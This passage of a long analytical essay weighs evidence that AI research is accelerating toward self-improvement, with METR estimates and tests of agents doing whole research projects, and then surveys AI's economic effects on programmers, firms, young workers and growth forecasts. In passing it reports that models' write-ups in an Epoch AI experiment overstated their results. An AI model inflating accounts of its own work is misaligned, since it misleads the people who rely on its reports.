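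The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR's staff guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

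The main public measurement behind this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

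In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, which is better than silence but doesn't replace the data.

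Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from METR's findings that full self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that its analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. His reading goes beyond the published numbers. A single doubling of the pace is compatible with every row of the table above, because r describes what happens after AI has taken over all the research, and people still do much of it.

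Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback from better models to AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself. They assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. The feedback sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort again, which requires roughly 15% more effort for each point. To meet that threshold, Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point above Opus 4.7, would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

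The paper's rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% a point. This assumes that Claude made engineers four times as productive while scores rose 16 points. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, and the paper describes it as very likely too high. But 9% is an average. If productivity had stayed flat for the first eight points and quadrupled over the next eight, the recent effect would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The paper acknowledges that the effect is growing, so its calculation is good evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration in 2025 but much weaker evidence about the end of 2026.

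### Whole research projects

Two tests from 2026 suggest that models are still far from replacing researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol's best effort achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew about the method.

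This was a hard test, because most human researchers would also fail to match a particular successful paper in one attempt. It covers a single invention, so it is little evidence of how often models might find something useful elsewhere.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional computing for experiments to produce a paper good enough for such a conference. The original authors graded one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

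The agents completed all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, which couldn't support much of a conclusion. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They asked other AI tools for dozens of reviews. None recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness reproduced nearly all of these failures.

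The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The researchers include Narayanan and Kapoor, whose view of AI as normal technology fits the result well. These are reasons to want more than two case studies, but grader bias is unlikely to explain why the AI left budgets unspent and exceeded length limits.

The tests and METR's estimate conflict less than they appear to. An engineer who never has an original idea can still double a laboratory's output if colleagues have more ideas than they can test. When the company Prime Intellect had agents optimise the training of a model, none found a fundamentally new method, but the better ones combined known methods well. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. It can clear the lower branches quickly,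 but the speed-up then depends on how much fruit is higher up and how fast the robot gets taller. On present evidence, models can do a large part of AI research but not yet all of it, and the simple model of an explosion requires them to do all of it.

### Whether the gains would reach other abilities

To sustain itself, the loop would need only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these could improve very quickly while the abilities that matter to most of the economy improved much more slowly. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. Software, mathematics and games would advance very quickly because computers can score the results, while messier work would progress slowly. METR's finding leaves this possibility open, since it concerns well-specified tasks.

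The experiments on transfer also give some reason for caution, because reinforcement learning on code did little to improve performance in law or finance. An AI that made such training ten times cheaper might therefore produce only a better programmer. Data could be another obstacle, since an AI can test a change to its own training code within hours but in biology might have to wait for cells to grow.

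Besides training models on code, an automated AI researcher could write practice tasks in law and accounting, or design better ways to score them. It might also discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to update a model's weights safely while the model works. Either discovery would help with many kinds of work, and the second would answer Patel's complaint that models don't improve on the job. Cunningham and colleagues mention such a discovery as a way for narrow progress to become broad. Agents have so far failed to produce original ideas of this kind, so the fourth premise depends partly on how good models become at research, not only on how fast they do it.

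### Forecasts

By METR's measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues point out that if this continues, by mid-2028 models will be able to do research projects that take people several months. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends Anthropic's internal figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

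Both dates depend on the trends continuing in the parts of research where models are weakest. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at designing experiments, and a model can remain bad at this while getting steadily better at long, well-specified tasks. But some forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate of about 2 times.

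Forecasts that rely on judgement vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which participants estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and software combined) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The study's participants answered before the acceleration that METR measured, and Anthropic is trying to build the kind of AI that Clark predicts.

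Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but says he isn't "particularly losing sleep over it", because firms would still have to adopt whatever a laboratory produced. This need for adoption would slow the effects of a narrow acceleration much more than the effects of an AI that could handle adoption itself.

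## Economic effects so far and economists' forecasts

So far, the gains from language models are large on some individual tasks, smaller for whole firms and hard to find in national figures. If skill at code and text could transform an economy by itself, programmers and writers should by now be finishing far more work, their employers should be selling more or employing fewer of them, and national output should be growing well above its usual 2% or so a year.

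### What people use models for

People who think of language models as tools for code, drafts and ideas are describing ChatGPT as it was in 2024 better than as it is now. OpenAI sorts a sample of one million messages a month, from adults with personal accounts, by topic. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
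|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related messages on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

(OpenAI counts requests for ideas as practical guidance, so brainstorming has no row of its own.)

The fall in programming doesn't mean people have stopped using models for code, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where much of this work probably now happens. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI paper, that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest outside the tool's original audience of software developers.

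Claude's users lean more towards code. The Decoder reports that coding was the most common use of Anthropic's chat service in February 2026, at 35%. In June, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what they produced and found that explanations and advice made up about a third, written documents another third, and code and other technical work about a sixth. The two figures are compatible because a conversation about a program can produce an explanation. The June figure also excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

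Many people also ask models for judgement, which tests suggest is one of their weaknesses. Help with decisions accounts for 21.6% of Americans' work messages to ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. These figures show that people find models useful for more than code and drafts, but they don't measure whether the advice is good. Message shares are also a poor guide to economic value, because a recipe and a contract can each count as one message.

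### Trials with programmers and writers

Early experiments found large productivity gains. In a 2023 trial by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks in about 40% less time, and graders rated their work higher. But the tasks were self-contained, which suits a model that has no information about the user's job.

METR got the opposite result in early 2025, when it let experienced programmers choose tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them time. A model's mistakes were probably more harmful to them than to Noy and Zhang's participants, since they already knew their projects well.

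METR began a second trial that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

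One programmer in the trial admitted avoiding issues that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose a programmer has one issue like that and nine others that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.5 with it. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 42.5, or about 35%. If the programmer holds back the long issue, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a pattern in METR's data that fits this explanation. AI sped up work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. The 12% figure covers only tasks that programmers were willing to submit, so it doesn't measure how much AI would have helped with the rest.

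A newer pilot avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't measure the benefit of using AI over working without it. Running time is also easy to score, and models should help most on tasks like that.

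### What firms gain

A programmer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily double the firm's output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million events such as code changes and meetings. They compared the change in output at firms that had adopted the tools with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. This removes influences that affect all the firms equally, but not the effects of other changes a firm may make when it adopts AI.

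Coding productivity rose, but the gains carried over only partly to software output or employment. With agents, this was because of code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Suppose a code change takes five hours to write and three to review. AI halves the writing time to 2.5 hours, but the less familiar code takes four hours to review. The total falls from 8 hours to 6.5, so the same staff can produce about 23% more. Review is now the bottleneck, so an even faster coding model would help little unless its code were also easier to check.

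Anthropic has found something similar among its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. But they couldn't keep up with the output. Even employees in non-technical roles would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so some built tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic sells these agents, and a rapidly growing company may close more sales per person for other reasons. Its admission that human attention is the bottleneck is more persuasive than the reported gains because it is less flattering to the product.

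Computer and mathematical occupations make up only about 4% of American employment, according to Anthropic, so even large gains in programming could be almost invisible in national figures. Halving the labour these occupations need over three years would save less than 0.7% of the country's labour a year, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary changes in growth. The absence of a visible boom is therefore good evidence that AI has not already transformed the economy, but AI could still have made programmers much more productive.

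### Young workers in exposed jobs

Language models may have affected employment most clearly among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed in 2022), up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier.

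Employers were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed, and experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. There was no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This growth is compatible with a large gap for young workers because those aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample. About 57% of them were in the exposed occupations, so a 19% shortfall among that 57% amounts to only about 1% of all jobs.

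The harder problem is to separate AI from everything else that happened after 2022. Interest rates rose, many firms adopted remote work, and the pandemic had disrupted the education of new graduates. Experienced workers provide one check, since a general slump in an occupation should affect them too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for differences between occupations, in effect comparing exposed jobs with less exposed jobs that were similar in other respects:

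| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, most against least exposed fifth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of graduates | −9 points |
| All three together | −8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, and the estimate with all three adjustments is not statistically significant. If employers want fewer graduates because their education was disrupted, the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI. But AI may be best at replacing the formal knowledge people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The data are not enough to tell which interpretation is right, partly because no occupation in the least exposed fifth consists mainly of graduates.

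The timing also raises doubts, because the decline began in mid-2020, well before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic, and they have since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal would have ended in late 2022, when the earlier gain had disappeared, but the decline continued for another 17 points. This is a good answer to the claim that the whole decline is a reversal of the pandemic gain, though some other long-running change could still be responsible.

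The result is also much weaker in national data. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll records. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

The researchers' best evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks over to Claude, but not where they mostly work through tasks with it. Changes in education or interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The gap also hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations or technology firms. So if AI is responsible, it is affecting hiring well beyond programming.

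The other American studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss have mixed results. Tucker (2026) found a similar pattern in government administrative records, with fewer people entering junior roles. Hyman and colleagues (2026) found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. But Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably after accounting for remote work. They used online professional profiles and job postings instead of payrolls, which may explain the difference.

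A general slowdown in hiring could also be part of the cause. Since 2022 employers have hired at a lower rate in every age group, in both exposed and less exposed jobs. This may hurt young people in exposed jobs most, because more of them start work at 22 or later, after university. But the payroll records show a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against this explanation.

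### Narrow ability or slow adoption

One explanation for these modest effects is that models can do too little of most jobs. Another is that they could already do much more, but firms have been slow to use them. If the first is right, larger gains would require better models, whereas if the second is right, the economy would keep gaining for years even if developers stopped improving models.

Some evidence points to slow adoption. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of Americans for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and described adoption at work as "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. If one accountant uses a model for a task and another doesn't, the model's abilities probably don't explain the difference, although the second accountant may have tried it and found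 it unreliable for her clients.

Firms that have already adopted AI thoroughly are a better test of its economic effects. At OpenAI, according to Johnston and colleagues, nearly everyone uses Codex, and in June 2026 the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with AI as in November 2025, though the amount of text is a poor measure of legal work. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on models had roughly doubled in speed. These companies do an unusual amount of software work, so their gains are probably larger than an insurer or a hospital could expect. Both still need people to check the work, which slow adoption can't explain.

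METR's pilot also suggests that ability still matters, because people worked nearly twice as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. A better model wouldn't have helped that much if slow adoption were the only problem. It is harder to tell whether ability or adoption causes the code-review bottleneck. Models may write code too unreliable to use without careful checking, or firms may not yet have changed a review process designed for human-written code. If review times fall at firms that keep the same model, adoption was the problem.

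Both explanations are probably right, but for different firms. Slow adoption can explain the results at a firm that has bought a chatbot and changed nothing else. At firms that use many AI agents, the limit is increasingly the work that models can't yet do reliably on their own.

### What economists expect

Most economists don't expect AI to remain a narrow tool. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran a survey on AI's effects on the American economy. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with outstanding forecasting records and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

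Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can run partly independent research laboratories. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and outperforms every freelance programmer, customer service agent, paralegal and clerical worker. It can write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract, and robots can navigate any home.

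In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, which leaves 39% for the slow one. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with standard forecasts of about 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term. So economists expect AI to become fairly capable but to add little to growth.

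Cunningham objects most to the respondents' forecasts for the rapid scenario. By his reading, they expected annual growth between 2025 and 2050 to be about 1.5 percentage points higher than in the slow scenario. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2% would be historic, doubling the economy in about 20 years instead of 35. But by 2050, the economy would be only about 45% larger than with slow progress. Cunningham thinks the rapid scenario describes something close to full AGI, which he calculates would soon make output roughly double every year. The scenario is also set in 2030, so AI would have another 20 years to improve by 2050.

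Some people have defended the low figures to Cunningham by saying that AGI could either raise or lower output, so a moderate average makes sense. He replies that such uncertainty should appear as a wide range of forecasts, with some very bad outcomes at the bottom. But the level that respondents thought growth had a 90% chance of exceeding tended to be higher in the rapid scenario than in their forecasts overall, so they evidently expected rapid progress to help growth even if things went relatively badly.

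His reply to that defence is convincing, but his comparison with full AGI is less convincing because his AGI can do every task, while the survey's wording is "most". A robot that can find its way around a home can't necessarily repair the boiler. If the remaining tasks are weak links, growth could be far below his estimate.

Even so, weak links alone don't easily explain a forecast as low as 45%. If tasks combine through a harmonic mean, a free and unlimited AI would make the economy 45% larger by taking over tasks that account for about 31% of costs, assuming the displaced workers stayed idle. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks, about 17% would be enough. An AI that surpasses people at most tasks should be able to take over more than that. The economists' forecast therefore makes sense only if computing and robots remain expensive, firms use AI for much less than it can do, or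 the tasks it can't do account for most of the economy's costs.
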